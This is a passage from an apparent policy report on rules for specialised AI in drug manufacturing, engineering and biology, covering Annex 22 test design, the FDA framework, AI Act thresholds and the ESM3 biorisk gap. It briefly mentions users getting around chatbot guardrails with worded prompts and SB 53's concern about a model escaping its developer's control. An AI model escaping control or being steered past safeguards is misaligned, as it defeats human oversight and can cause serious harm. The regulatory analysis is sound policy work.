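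Alstrup's group has considered keeping the exclusion, allowing language models under human oversight, or allowing them with technical safeguards. BioProcess Online's *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026) quotes Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the inspectors' working group, as saying the drafters would decide whether to classify models by their impact instead of their type. EMA held a workshop on this in June 2026. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* lists the questions for the experts, including whether some critical decisions are too risky for any combination of safeguards and oversight. According to EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026), speakers from industry and professional associations were to present all six topics.

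### Defining the job and the pass mark

A frozen image classifier would probably be acceptable whichever way EMA decides. For example, a company that fills glass vials with an injectable medicine might want a camera and a neural network to replace the people who inspect every vial for cracks, particles and badly fitted stoppers.

The company must first describe the intended use, including the common and rare variations in the images. Air bubbles can look like particles, for example, and a harmless scratch can look like a crack. A process expert is responsible for this description, which must be approved before the acceptance tests begin. Where relevant, the company also divides the vials into subgroups based on characteristics such as the type and severity of defect.

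The same kind of expert then sets the acceptance criteria. These cannot be lower than what the existing process, here human inspection, already achieves. Drapeau thinks most organisations have never measured the error rate of their human inspectors. A factory could do so by slipping vials with known defects into the inspectors' normal work. Suppose it gets these results:

| | Cracked vials (80% of defective vials) | Vials with particles (20%) | All defective vials |
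|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors catch | 95% | 80% | 92% |
| Camera catches | 99% | 70% | 93.2% |

The camera is better overall but misses 50% more particles than the inspectors do. The draft allows different criteria for different subgroups but doesn't state whether the model must match the old process in each one. The final text should require it to do so wherever one defect is more dangerous than another.

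### Finding 299 defective vials

The test set must represent the full range of intended use and be large enough to give "adequate statistical confidence". The draft does not define "adequate". Suppose the company wants to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the camera catches at least 99 per cent of defective vials. By the exact formula behind the 3/n rule, the number of defective test vials, n, must satisfy

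0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The camera must therefore catch all of 299 defective vials. If the company allows one miss, it needs 473.

A good camera can easily fail this test. One that catches 99.5 per cent of defective vials on average has only a 22 per cent chance of catching all 299, and even a 99.9 per cent camera fails about a quarter of the time. A company might therefore keep testing until it gets a clean result. A camera that catches exactly 99 per cent would pass a single test about one time in twenty, but would have a 40 per cent chance of passing at least one of ten tests on fresh vials. The draft therefore requires the company to record which data it used for testing, when, and how many times, and to investigate any failure to meet the criteria.

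The 299 vials support a claim about defective vials overall, provided the defect types occur in the proportions tested. If the sample includes about 60 vials of each of five defect types, a perfect result supports a claim that the camera catches only about 95 per cent of each type. To support a claim of 99 per cent for every type, the company needs 299 vials of each, or 1,495 in total.

Collecting enough defective vials could take a long time. Suppose the factory makes 20,000 vials a day and 1 in 1,000, or 20 a day, is defective. If the five types of defect are equally common, it takes about 75 production days to collect 299 of each. A type that makes up 1 per cent of defects would take more than four years. The company could damage vials on purpose, but artificial cracks may be easier to see than natural ones. The draft discourages generating test data, for example with generative AI, and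 requires a full justification from any company that does it.

Confirming that the labels are right may require several experts, laboratory tests or validated equipment. If one sound vial is labelled as cracked, a camera that classifies every vial correctly could fail its test.

The draft also has unusually detailed rules against data leakage. A company that takes its test data from a larger pool must separate it before training begins, and the developers must never have had access to it. The company must store the test data in one place, keep no other copies and log every access. If a small company cannot fully separate its staff, someone who has seen the test data may work on training only alongside a colleague who hasn't. A physical object used for training generally cannot appear in the final test, so the company can't train on one photograph of a cracked vial and test on another photograph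 of the same vial. Researchers who fill in a leakage checklist make similar promises voluntarily, but a medicine factory would have to show inspectors the logs.

The draft covers training data in much less detail. The European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* lists the quality of this data among the annex's main concerns, yet the draft has two sections on test data and none on training data. Many respondents asked for one that also covers bias. A good test can reveal that the training data lacked examples of a rare crack, but finding that out before training takes less work.

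### Heat maps and undecided vials

During testing, the company must record which features led to each decision, using a method such as a heat map where applicable. Someone must review these features before the company approves the test results. If the heat map for a rejected vial highlights a crack, the decision probably has a sound basis. If it highlights a batch number printed on the glass, the network may have learned that one batch contained many defects.

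This review might have exposed the flaw in the factory inspection model that Kauffmann and colleagues studied, which relied partly on fine detail in the background. But the model relied mostly on the real defects, so a reviewer who looked at a few heat maps might have approved it. A heat map is also less informative when a network misses a crack, because there may be no highlighted area to check.

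The draft also asks companies to log the model's confidence and to consider an "undecided" outcome when confidence is very low. The vial camera could pass vials with less than a 2 per cent estimated chance of a defect, reject those above 60 per cent, and send the rest to an inspector as undecided. If 0.5 per cent of the 20,000 daily vials were undecided, the inspector would have to examine 100 a day, which is manageable.

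However, the company must decide how to count vials in the test when the camera is undecided about them. Suppose the camera is undecided about 4 per cent of defective vials and inspectors miss a fifth of those. The factory would then ship 0.8 per cent of its defective vials even if the camera made no other mistakes, and a 99 per cent detection target allows only 1 per cent. The company should therefore test the camera and the inspectors together, as well as the camera alone.

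### When the glass supplier changes

A year later, the factory buys vials from a different supplier. The new glass is slightly greener and reflects more light near the neck. This is a distribution shift, even though the network hasn't changed. All 299 test vials were made of the old glass, so the test result still holds for that glass but gives no statistical bound for the new one.

The draft requires a company to evaluate any change to the physical objects that a model receives as input, and to fully justify any decision not to retest. For the vial camera, that decision would be hard to justify without some test results on the new glass.

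A quick check with 30 defective vials would be weak evidence. If detection had fallen from 99 to 95 per cent, the camera would miss five times as many defective vials but still have a 21 per cent chance of catching all 30. A full retest needs another 299 defective vials, and the factory has none made of the new glass. The factory could go back to human inspection while it collects them, or have people inspect every vial that the camera passes.

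If the company retrains the network on images of the new glass, it has a new model, so the result for the old glass no longer applies either. A factory that still had both kinds in stock would need 299 defective vials of each to test the new model.

The draft also requires regular monitoring, both of the model's performance and of whether its inputs still resemble those in its intended use. For example, the factory could track the average brightness of the images and the share of undecided vials. If that share jumped from 0.5 to 3 per cent on the first day of the new glass, the staff would know to investigate. But the share would not rise if the network passed cracked vials with high confidence because it could no longer detect the cracks. Inserting vials with known defects would reveal this problem, but the draft does not specifically require such a test.

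### Who signs for the batch

A company may test a model less thoroughly if a human operator makes the final decision with the model's help. The company must then include the operator's responsibility in the description of the model's intended use, and monitor the operator's training and consistency as it would for any manual process. It must also keep records of the operator's reviews. For a critical process, the operator may have to check every output.

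A case in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* shows what human checks can miss. Sachin Bhandari, a consultant, advised a drug company that used an AI tool to rate the seriousness of production problems. The quality team approved every rating, and each looked reasonable. When the team compared several months of ratings by site, it found that one packaging site had never received a "high", although some of its problems should have. The tool's training data came from a site that made sterile products, and the tool gave low or medium ratings when it did not find words such as "sterile".

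Someone who inspects vials one at a time could miss a similar pattern, such as a camera that passes more cracked vials from one filling line than from another. The company therefore also needs someone to compare results across lines, shifts and suppliers.

In the EU, a batch can be released only after a Qualified Person, a named professional with legally defined qualifications, certifies that the factory made and checked it according to the law and the medicine's marketing authorisation. The draft doesn't mention the Qualified Person or transfer this duty to a model or its supplier. The Qualified Person can't examine every vial, so in practice they rely on the test report, the change records and the people who maintain them.

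A manufacturer remains responsible when it uses an outside supplier. Under the draft, it must have the model's documentation available and review it, even if a supplier trained and tested the model. McGhee describes an inspection of clinical research at a large drug company that had relied on a cloud supplier's assurances about a critical system. Nobody had validated the system, and the supplier refused to deal with the auditors. The dispute delayed a product's approval by four months.

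American rules give a similar role to a manufacturer's quality unit. According to Drapeau, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent a warning letter in April 2026 to a company that had used AI-generated specifications and production records without adequate review by its quality unit.

### The FDA's credibility framework

The FDA published its own draft guidance in January 2025. It concerns AI that produces information or data to support regulatory decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, so it covers clinical trials as well as manufacturing. It doesn't exclude any type of model. A company follows seven steps:

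1. State the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, meaning what the model will do and what other evidence will bear on the question.
3. Assess the risk of relying on the model.
4. Plan how to show that its output is credible for that use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for that use.

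The risk in step 3 depends on two things. Model influence is how much the model's output counts relative to other evidence. Decision consequence is how much harm a wrong decision could cause. The higher the two are together, the stronger the evidence must be. Applied to the vial camera, the assessment might look like this:

| Use of the camera | Model influence | Decision consequence | Evidence needed |
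|---|---|---|---|
| It alone decides which vials to ship | High | High | Most |
| It rejects vials, and people inspect all the others | Lower | High | Less |
| It sorts already rejected vials by defect for a maintenance report | High | Low | Least |

If the evidence falls short, the company can improve the model, collect more evidence, add an independent check that reduces the model's influence, or change the intended use. An independent check does little to reduce risk if, for example, inspectors trust the camera and barely look at the vials it passes. The model then has more influence than the company assumed in its assessment.

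The FDA's approach is more flexible than the EU's draft Annex 22, but it gives a company less certainty about how much testing is enough. For a vial-inspection camera whose model is frozen, the two lead to much the same work, because both require a defined use, a plan made before the test and a record of the results. They differ most on language models, which the EU draft excludes from critical uses. A company could propose one to the FDA for such a use and try to show that it is credible.

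Drapeau still described the FDA guidance as a draft in August 2026. FDA staff are likely to see more such cases, since RAPS's *FDA review details use of manufacturing process models in drug applications* describes growing use of these models, which include more than machine learning.

EMA and the FDA also published joint principles for good AI practice in drug development in January 2026, and they are preparing a shared glossary of about 50 terms. At a meeting with EMA in February, industry groups welcomed the principles but asked for practical guidance with templates, checklists and examples. The regulators replied that very detailed rules may not be feasible because so much depends on context. That is partly true, but a worked example of how to calculate test size would apply to nearly every inspection system.

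### Whether a frozen model can still improve

A company can still update a frozen model by collecting new images, retraining the network, testing the new version and installing it under change control. In a critical use, it cannot let the model change itself between tests, or retrain it every day as the researchers did with BCOOLER.

The restriction to frozen models seems right for vial inspection. If the network changed during a batch, different versions would inspect the first and last vials, and a single test result could not show how well both versions worked. With a frozen model, investigators can also feed in a stored photograph after a complaint and see exactly what the model decided at the time.

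Freezing the network can delay improvements, though. If each new version needs a fresh test set that takes 75 days to collect, the factory may keep using a worse network for months after its engineers build a better one. Reusing the old test set is quicker, and the draft does not forbid it, but repeatedly adjusting the network to improve its score on the same vials would be a form of data leakage.

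A company could shorten the delay by continuously setting aside defective vials for future tests and agreeing in advance which changes require which retests. Regulators could also let models adapt within fixed limits if their errors are easy to detect. They have less reason to allow this for vial inspection, because the factory may never find out about a missed crack.

### What inspectors can check

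Most of the draft's requirements leave evidence that an inspector can examine without being an expert in neural networks. An inspector can check whether the company approved the criteria before the test, who opened the test data and how many times the company used it. The company must also keep the test data and, where relevant, the physical test objects. Because a deterministic model gives the same output for the same input, an inspector could ask staff to run stored images through the frozen network and compare the results with the original report.

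Other requirements depend on expert judgement, because a company could produce complete records for a poor test. An inspector would need some knowledge of statistics to notice that 60 vials of each defect type are too few to support a claim of 99 per cent detection for each. The inspector would also need to understand both machine learning and the product to judge whether the test images cover the rare variations, or whether a heat map shows what drove a decision.

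Inspectors have had little preparation for inspecting AI systems. EMA's annual report lists five EU training courses for inspectors in 2025, on quality risk management, quality control laboratories, report writing, data integrity and advanced therapies. None was specifically about AI, though the data integrity course would help with access logs. PIC/S's 2026 calendar included a seminar for inspectors on the draft annex. A news item published alongside Pütz's *AI in the GMP Environment* reports that in November the PIC/S Committee supported setting up an expert group on AI. Smaller inspectorates could use such a group to share specialists.

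## Rules written for text and image generators

The inspectors who drafted Annex 22 had systems like the vial camera in mind, but the AI laws that get the most public attention seldom apply to such systems. Those laws usually impose duties based on how much computing a model's training took, whether the model produces text or images, or whether the public can use it. A network that detects worn bearings or estimates the drag on a wing rarely meets these conditions.

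### The AI Act and what counts as an AI system

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems into four risk categories. It prohibits a few uses, such as most emotion recognition at work. It permits high-risk systems under detailed requirements, and EU product law largely determines which machine components count as high-risk. Systems in the third category have transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot. Most other systems have few duties or none. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which companies use to build many different products.

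The Act's rules for systems apply only to an "AI system", as the European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) point out. The Act defines this as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. A bearing classifier fits that definition, but it is less clear whether a simulation surrogate does. According to Hogan Lovells' *What is an AI system?*, the Commission does not count traditional physics models as AI systems, even if machine learning makes them faster. The developer of a wing-drag surrogate could argue that it is only a faster physics model, but a regulator could reply that it replaces the physics model altogether.

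ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), from an Irish civil liberties group, argues that logistic regression meets the legal definition of an AI system, although the Commission's guidelines exclude it. The guidelines also exclude models that approximate physics simulations to get results faster. This seems hard to justify on safety grounds, because a learned approximation can fail on inputs that the original simulation handles correctly.

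### The test for a general-purpose model

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out a simpler test, because the Commission could not list every relevant task and did not want to burden the many developers who have to check their models. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP) and the model can generate language, or images or video from text.

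A common estimate of training compute is

FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training examples processed

For language models, an example is a word or part of a word. A model with a billion parameters would reach the threshold of 10²³ FLOP after training on about 17 trillion examples. A hypothetical fault detector with a million parameters that goes through 30,000 recordings 100 times needs about 1.8 × 10¹³ FLOP, less than one five-billionth of the threshold. Some networks reuse each parameter many times within one recording, but even if this increased the detector's computation a thousandfold, the total would still be far below the threshold.

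Some specialised models do need a great deal of computing, and the Commission's examples show that they are still outside the definition:

| What the model is trained for | Training compute (FLOP) | Meets the simple test? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad range of text, mostly from the internet | 10²⁴ | Yes | Probably |
| Text, but it cannot do a wide range of tasks | 10²² | No, too little computing | No |
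| Transcribing speech | 10²⁴ | Yes | No, too narrow |
| Increasing the resolution of images | 10²⁴ | Yes | No, too narrow |
| Playing chess or video games | 10²⁴ | No, wrong kind of output | No |
| Modelling weather patterns or physical systems | 10²⁴ | No, wrong kind of output | No |

The Commission applies its own test loosely. It says the image-sharpening model passes because it can generate images, although the test's wording covers only images generated from text. The weather model is clearly outside the definition, because it produces the wrong kind of output and does only a narrow set of tasks. Its accuracy doesn't matter, so it would be excluded whether it missed every record heatwave or predicted them all.

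A model that fails the simple test still counts as general-purpose if it can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. Whether a model meets this condition might one day be a question for networks trained on readings from hundreds of kinds of machine, or for models of protein and DNA sequences.

A factory could also adapt a general-purpose model to inspect photographs of welds. The European Commission says that the factory takes on a model provider's duties only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Otherwise those duties stay with the original developer, who must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP generally have further duties, including adversarial testing and incident reporting. None of these duties requires anyone to measure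 how many cracked welds the adapted model misses.

The Commission originally proposed a threshold of 10²² FLOP (Orrick's *EU Commission*, 2025). It raised this to 10²³ because several of the smaller models it had used as examples came from academic groups and non-profits. The Commission can revise the guidelines, but in May 2026 its official page still listed only the July 2025 version (European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, 2025). A July 2026 update from the law firm Mayer Brown, *EU AI Act News* (2026), gives two conflicting 2026 dates for the guidelines but the same threshold of 10²³.

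### Labels for synthetic content

Legislators wrote Article 50 of the AI Act to protect people from deception. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list impersonation, misinformation and fraud among the risks. Two of the article's duties come closest to applying to industrial systems.

One rule is the duty to tell people that they are interacting with an AI system. It applies only when the system and a person exchange information directly, in both directions. A fault detector that only shows a technician a warning does not meet this condition, and the Commission names predictive maintenance in factories as an example outside the duty. If the supplier adds a chat window where technicians can ask about the warning, the duty applies to the chat window but still not to the detector.

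The other is the duty to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. The European Commission says that "text" can include sequences of numbers that people can read and interpret, but it excludes short sequences of numbers or words, sensor recordings, and outputs that pass only between machines. A result such as "inner ring damaged" or "212 newtons" therefore needs no mark.

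A surrogate comes closer to triggering this duty, because engineers often want to see a picture of the airflow. If the network calculates the pressures and an ordinary plotting program colours them in, the picture is probably exempt because the plotting is simple data processing. If the network generates the picture itself, the supplier may have to mark it. The Commission exempts some industrial uses, but only if the output is strictly technical, a limited group of professionals at the supplier and the user will see it, and nobody intends to share it outside the company.

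An engineering consultancy that planned to send the picture to a client would not meet the last condition. The client would then learn from the mark that AI had produced the picture, but not that the pressure near the wing tip was wrong by 20 per cent.

Under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, a weather service that publishes a storm bulletin written by a language model must disclose that AI wrote it, unless someone has reviewed the text and an editor takes responsibility for it. The article does not require the service to disclose that the wind forecast used in the bulletin came from a machine-learning model.

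The duties took effect on 2 August 2026. According to Faegre Drinker (2026), suppliers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking content, and fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

### California and China

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, applies to far fewer models. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a thousand times the Commission's threshold. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. A bearing-fault detector is not a foundation model and uses far less computation in training. A surrogate model for airflow would not qualify even if its training exceeded 10²⁶ operations, because it has only one task.

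SB 53's heaviest duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. These are risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from causes such as help with weapons or a model escaping its developer's control. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, notes that the plan must also cover frontier models used only inside the company. If a specialised controller caused an explosion that killed 60 people at a chemical plant, SB 53 would not apply, despite the death toll, because the controller is not a frontier model.

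China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services that provide generated text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. Companies and research institutes that use the technology without offering such a service are exempt. A fault detector inside a factory and a surrogate model in a design office do not generate this kind of content, and the public cannot use them.

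A weather app with a learned forecast is harder to rule out, because the phrase "other content" is open-ended. Most of the duties concern matters such as labels, illegal content and the source of training data. Providers must also improve the accuracy and reliability of what they generate, but the measures don't set an acceptable error for a wind forecast.

### Why the methods do not carry over

Even if lawmakers extended these rules to specialised systems, the usual safety methods for chatbots and image generators would do little to make those systems safer. In refusal training, developers collect harmful requests and train the model to decline them more often. In prompt testing, people try different wordings to see whether they can get a forbidden answer. A content filter is a separate program that blocks forbidden requests or answers. A watermark is a hidden pattern in the choice of words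 or pixels that software can detect.

These methods have limits even for the models they were designed for. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, observe that users can sometimes get around such guardrails with a few cleverly worded prompts. Specialised systems pose a more basic problem, because the text of an output may not show whether it is dangerous. A filter can often recognise bomb-making instructions from the text alone, but "212 newtons" could be right for one wing and dangerously wrong for another. Nor is a bearing's vibration a request that a model could refuse, and a watermark would identify the source of a number without showing whether the number was right.

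An engineer who relies on that number needs to know how far off it might be. Suppose the surrogate's developer sets aside 99 wing designs that the network has never seen, runs the full simulation on each, and ranks the surrogate's errors from smallest to largest. The 95th smallest error is 4 newtons. If a new design comes from the same family of wings, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is no larger than the 95th is therefore

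95 / 100 = 95 per cent

Using a method called conformal prediction, the software can now report 212 ± 4 newtons. The method works without knowing how the network reaches its answer. Averaged over designs, the range contains the correct value 95 per cent of the time, but it may do so less often for unusual wings.

The engineer also needs to know which wings the bound covers. If all 99 wings were swept back between 20 and 35 degrees, it does not cover a wing swept back 45 degrees. The software should give no estimate for that design and send it to the full simulation. This is the closest equivalent to a chatbot's refusal, but it depends on whether the developer tested similar wings rather than on what the user intends to do.

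Finally, the design office has to keep checking for errors, which it could do by running the full simulation on a random sample of new designs. If the true rate of errors larger than 4 newtons were 5 per cent, it would expect about two in a sample of 40. Chance alone would produce six or more less than 2 per cent of the time, so finding six would give the office good reason to suspect that its designs had changed.

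### When a research model goes to work

The AI Act contains two exemptions for research. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, even if the developer plans to sell it, but does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, along with their output.

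*Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions* (Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis, 2026) argues that both exemptions depend on distinctions that are hard to make in practice. The Act defines neither "scientific research" nor "real-world conditions". Researchers' plans change, and some funders require universities to work with companies from the start. If a university buys a commercial tool for diagnosing lung cancer and uses it only for research, the exemption does not apply, because the company developed the tool for patients. If a team starts building a melanoma detector for a hospital but decides midway to use it only for research, it is unclear whether the exemption applies.

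Meszaros and colleagues also worry that companies could use the exemptions to avoid the rules. In one hypothetical case, a device in a hospital room sends live data to the developer's laboratory, where the system makes predictions that no doctor sees. They think this may count as real-world testing if the system is doing the job it was designed for. They expect most attempts to evade the Act to fail, but warn that very strict enforcement could discourage honest research or push it to other countries.

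A bearing detector could go through similar stages. It is exempt while a university develops it on a test rig. The researchers then connect it to machines at a partner's factory and record its output without showing it to anyone. This may already be real-world testing, by the reasoning in the hospital case. When the factory turns on the alarms, the detector is in service for a purpose other than research, and the exemption no longer applies.

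Meszaros and colleagues ask whether a model that began as research could ever be used for anything else. The European Commission has since said that, for Article 50 of the EU AI Act, it can, but the relevant transparency duties then apply. A factory can become the legally responsible provider of a detector it never sells because, as Pistillo explains, putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use.

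The original researchers may also have duties under the EU AI Act. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that scientists who publish models or code on platforms such as GitHub could be liable. This risk seems small for a bearing detector, because publishing code for free is often not a commercial activity and the Act imposes few duties for such a system.

Losing the exemption may also change little at the factory, because the rules described here do not require anyone to retest the detector on the factory's own machines unless it counts as high-risk. A detector that scored well on the test rig could still perform as badly in the factory as Alam and colleagues' classifier did when the shaft slowed down.

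### The case for leaving specialised systems out

Lawmakers may have had good reasons for not covering these systems. Mayer Brown describes a "deliberate judgment" in how the EU AI Act treats products. It applies directly to high-risk AI in some products, such as medical devices, but leaves the detailed requirements for aircraft and cars to those sectors' own laws. In July 2026 the EU moved machinery into the second group. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* quotes the official reason, that applying the machinery regulation and the AI Act together might lead to overlaps.

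Coglianese and Crum argue more generally for separate treatment. Regulators can often describe in detail how a single-function tool should be designed and who should use it. They cannot do this for a model with countless uses, so Coglianese and Crum recommend rules that make its developers and users manage the risks themselves.

The argument is convincing for duties about content. Requiring the supplier of a fault detector to write a copyright policy for vibration recordings or watermark its alarms would make the detector more expensive without helping it catch more faults. The aviation and medicines regulators ask more useful questions, about operating conditions, test data and error rates.

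But the argument holds only if each sector has suitable rules. Annex 22 is still a draft, EASA's detailed specifications are still a proposal, and CISA's advice to infrastructure operators is voluntary. A surrogate model sold to design offices may not be covered by any AI-specific rules. Laws on the finished aircraft or bridge still apply, but checking compliance with them may not reveal that an early design decision depended on a bad estimate. The gap matters less for a fault detector whose misses cost only money, because the plant pays for them and so has a reason to test the detector properly.

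The European Commission says that providers of general-purpose models must give companies that build on them information about intended tasks, input and output formats, and the data used for training and testing. A similar duty would be useful for specialised systems. A plant operator that buys a fault detector has to negotiate for such information in its contract. Requiring suppliers to disclose the conditions in which they tested a detector and the errors they found would take them little work, since a competent supplier already has those records.

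## Biological models and the risk of misuse

Some models trained on protein or DNA sequences could cause harm even when their output is correct, because someone could use an accurate design to make a disease more dangerous. This differs from the risk posed by a fault detector or a wing-drag surrogate, which causes harm through errors. Technology is dual-use when the same ability can serve both peaceful and hostile purposes.

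Experts disagree about how large this risk is today. The EU's AI Act mentions biological weapons among the dangers of powerful AI, but it seems not to cover most models built specifically for biology.

### What the models predict and design

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids. Their order largely determines the shape the chain folds into, and the shape largely determines what the protein does in the body. DNA carries the instructions for making proteins.

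AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins and other molecules fit together, and Evo 2, from the Arc Institute in California, models DNA on the scale of whole genomes. ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, works with a protein's sequence, structure and function at once. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that a user enters whatever is known about a protein and the model fills in the rest. For instance, a user could enter part of a sequence and a few keywords for the desired function, and ESM3 would propose a complete protein. A laboratory still has to make the protein and test whether it works.

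Medicine could benefit greatly from such models. According to the Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2012, a total fall of more than a hundredfold. A model that identifies the most promising candidates reduces the need for experiments on the others, although every drug must still pass animal and human trials.

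A model that predicts how a virus might mutate can help developers design a vaccine that keeps working, but the same predictions could help someone look for a version of the virus that the vaccine does not stop.

Many biological tools raise no concern about misuse. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, largely sets aside tools for tasks such as quality control and benign classification. It focuses on design tools, especially in combination with AI agents. These agents can plan a project and operate the tools themselves, which may reduce the expertise a user needs.

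### How much a better design would help

Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They based these judgements on the model's documentation and did no experiments. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all seven is the product of their individual chances:

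P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₇

In an invented example, a person must complete seven steps, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of success, so the overall chance of success is about 0.8 per cent. If a model raises the chance to 75 per cent for four of the steps, the overall chance rises to about 4 per cent, five times as high. Now suppose that one of the other three steps requires laboratory skill that the person lacks, and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The model still multiplies the overall chance by five, but only from about 1.6 in a million to 8 in a million.

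Much of the disagreement is about which of these examples is closer to reality. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Hooker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the research on language models and biological tools. It found that the studies were at an early stage and often speculative or weak in method, and concluded that the models available at the time posed no immediate risk. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (US National Academies, 2025) found that biological models had only a limited ability to predict what makes a pathogen cause disease.

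Both assessments are more than a year old, and the field is moving fast. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) reports that researchers have since used AI to design complete viral genomes and made working viruses from them. Those viruses infect only bacteria, so the result shows progress in design but is little evidence of whether a model could predict disease in people. Claims about what biological models can do also need the scrutiny that Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues gave to the gene-change models, which performed worse than simple addition.

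### How ESM3 compares with the AI Act

ESM3 comes in three sizes, with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download an open version of the smallest. The larger two run only on the company's servers, behind a safety filter.

Qureshi and colleagues asked whether the AI Act requires EvolutionaryScale to assess and reduce the risk of misuse. That duty applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", so ESM3 would first have to count as general-purpose.

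| Criterion | ESM3 |
|---|---|
| *General-purpose:* other systems can build on it | Yes |
| Significant generality and a wide range of distinct tasks | Unclear, since it does many tasks but all of them concern proteins |
| At least a billion parameters and a large amount of unlabelled training data, which the Act's preamble treats as a sign of generality | Yes |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of training compute | Yes for the largest version |
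| Generates language, or images or video from text | No, if "language" means human language |
| *Systemic risk:* more than 10²⁵ FLOP | No |
| Or the European Commission designates it because of its capabilities or impact | Possible, but only for a general-purpose model |

The language criterion, which comes from the Commission's guidelines rather than the Act itself, is the main reason ESM3 is excluded. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate the model. Hopkins (2025) identified the same gap six months earlier in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law*.

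This outcome fits poorly with the Act's text. The preamble warns about AI that makes weapons easier to develop, and the list of factors for designating a model mentions biological sequences as a type of input or output. Legislators may have had protein and DNA models in mind, though the mention of sequences could also cover a broad model that handles them among other things.

The two analyses disagree about ESM3's training compute. Qureshi and colleagues give 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the smallest version, while Hopkins gives 10²⁴ for the largest. The usual estimate favours Hopkins. For 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion pieces of training data that Qureshi and colleagues report, one pass through the data takes

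6 × (1.4 × 10⁹) × (7.71 × 10¹¹) ≈ 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

Training would have to go through the data more than 15 times to reach even 10²³. The open version, the only one people can copy and alter, therefore probably fails the compute criterion as well as the language one.

### Ways to close the gap

Hopkins proposes two readings of the existing rules. One is that protein sequences are a language, because ESM3 reads and writes them much as a chatbot reads and writes English. This argument seems weak, because chess moves can also be written as strings of symbols, yet the Commission lists chess models as outside the definition. Its guidelines single out language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, which suggests that the Commission means human language.

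The other reading relies on the provision for models that fail the simple test but can still do a wide range of tasks. Hopkins argues that ESM3 is general within biology, and that biological models become more capable in combination because one model's output can be the next one's input. The first argument is stronger. Almost any program can supply input to another, so the second argument would need some limit.

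Hopkins wants the Commission to settle the matter for all biological models at once, because case-by-case decisions could be inconsistent and miss models that nobody brings forward. Qureshi and colleagues consider a decision on ESM3 the easiest short-term remedy, but would prefer to combine it with new guidelines. These could drop the language requirement or add a test for generality within one field. If the guidelines only dropped the language requirement and kept the threshold of 10²³ FLOP, the open version of ESM3 would probably still fail the simple test.

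Qureshi and colleagues also suggest amending the Act so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose. This change would take the longest but fits the concern best, because a model that predicts a single hazardous property could be dangerous without being general.

Their last suggestion is to use other laws, for example by adding biological models to the EU's export controls on dual-use goods. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) give a reason for caution in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, where they argue that US rules meant to stop the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the risk.

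None of these remedies can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

### Why computing power is a poor guide

Training compute is a rough guide to what a language model can do, but a less reliable one for biological models. *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, by the AI research group Epoch AI, found that reported training compute for biological models ranged from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP. Even the largest training run used only about a hundredth of the compute used for leading language models. Epoch AI thinks that the amount and quality of data limit progress more than compute does, and that compute may matter even less for the abilities relevant to misuse.

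A team can also avoid most of the computing by adapting an existing model. Of the 1,196 models that Epoch AI counted, 253 were adaptations, including 58 built on ESM-2, an older model related to ESM3. A threshold low enough to cover every risky adaptation would also cover hundreds of harmless university projects.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit that also works on biological threats, recommends looking at the amount and kind of training data as well. That seems practical, because Epoch AI could identify the training data for 1,009 of the models but estimate the compute for only a small subset. A regulator could first check whether a model was trained on data about dangerous pathogens, and only then how large it is.

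### How many tools are risky, and how many have safeguards

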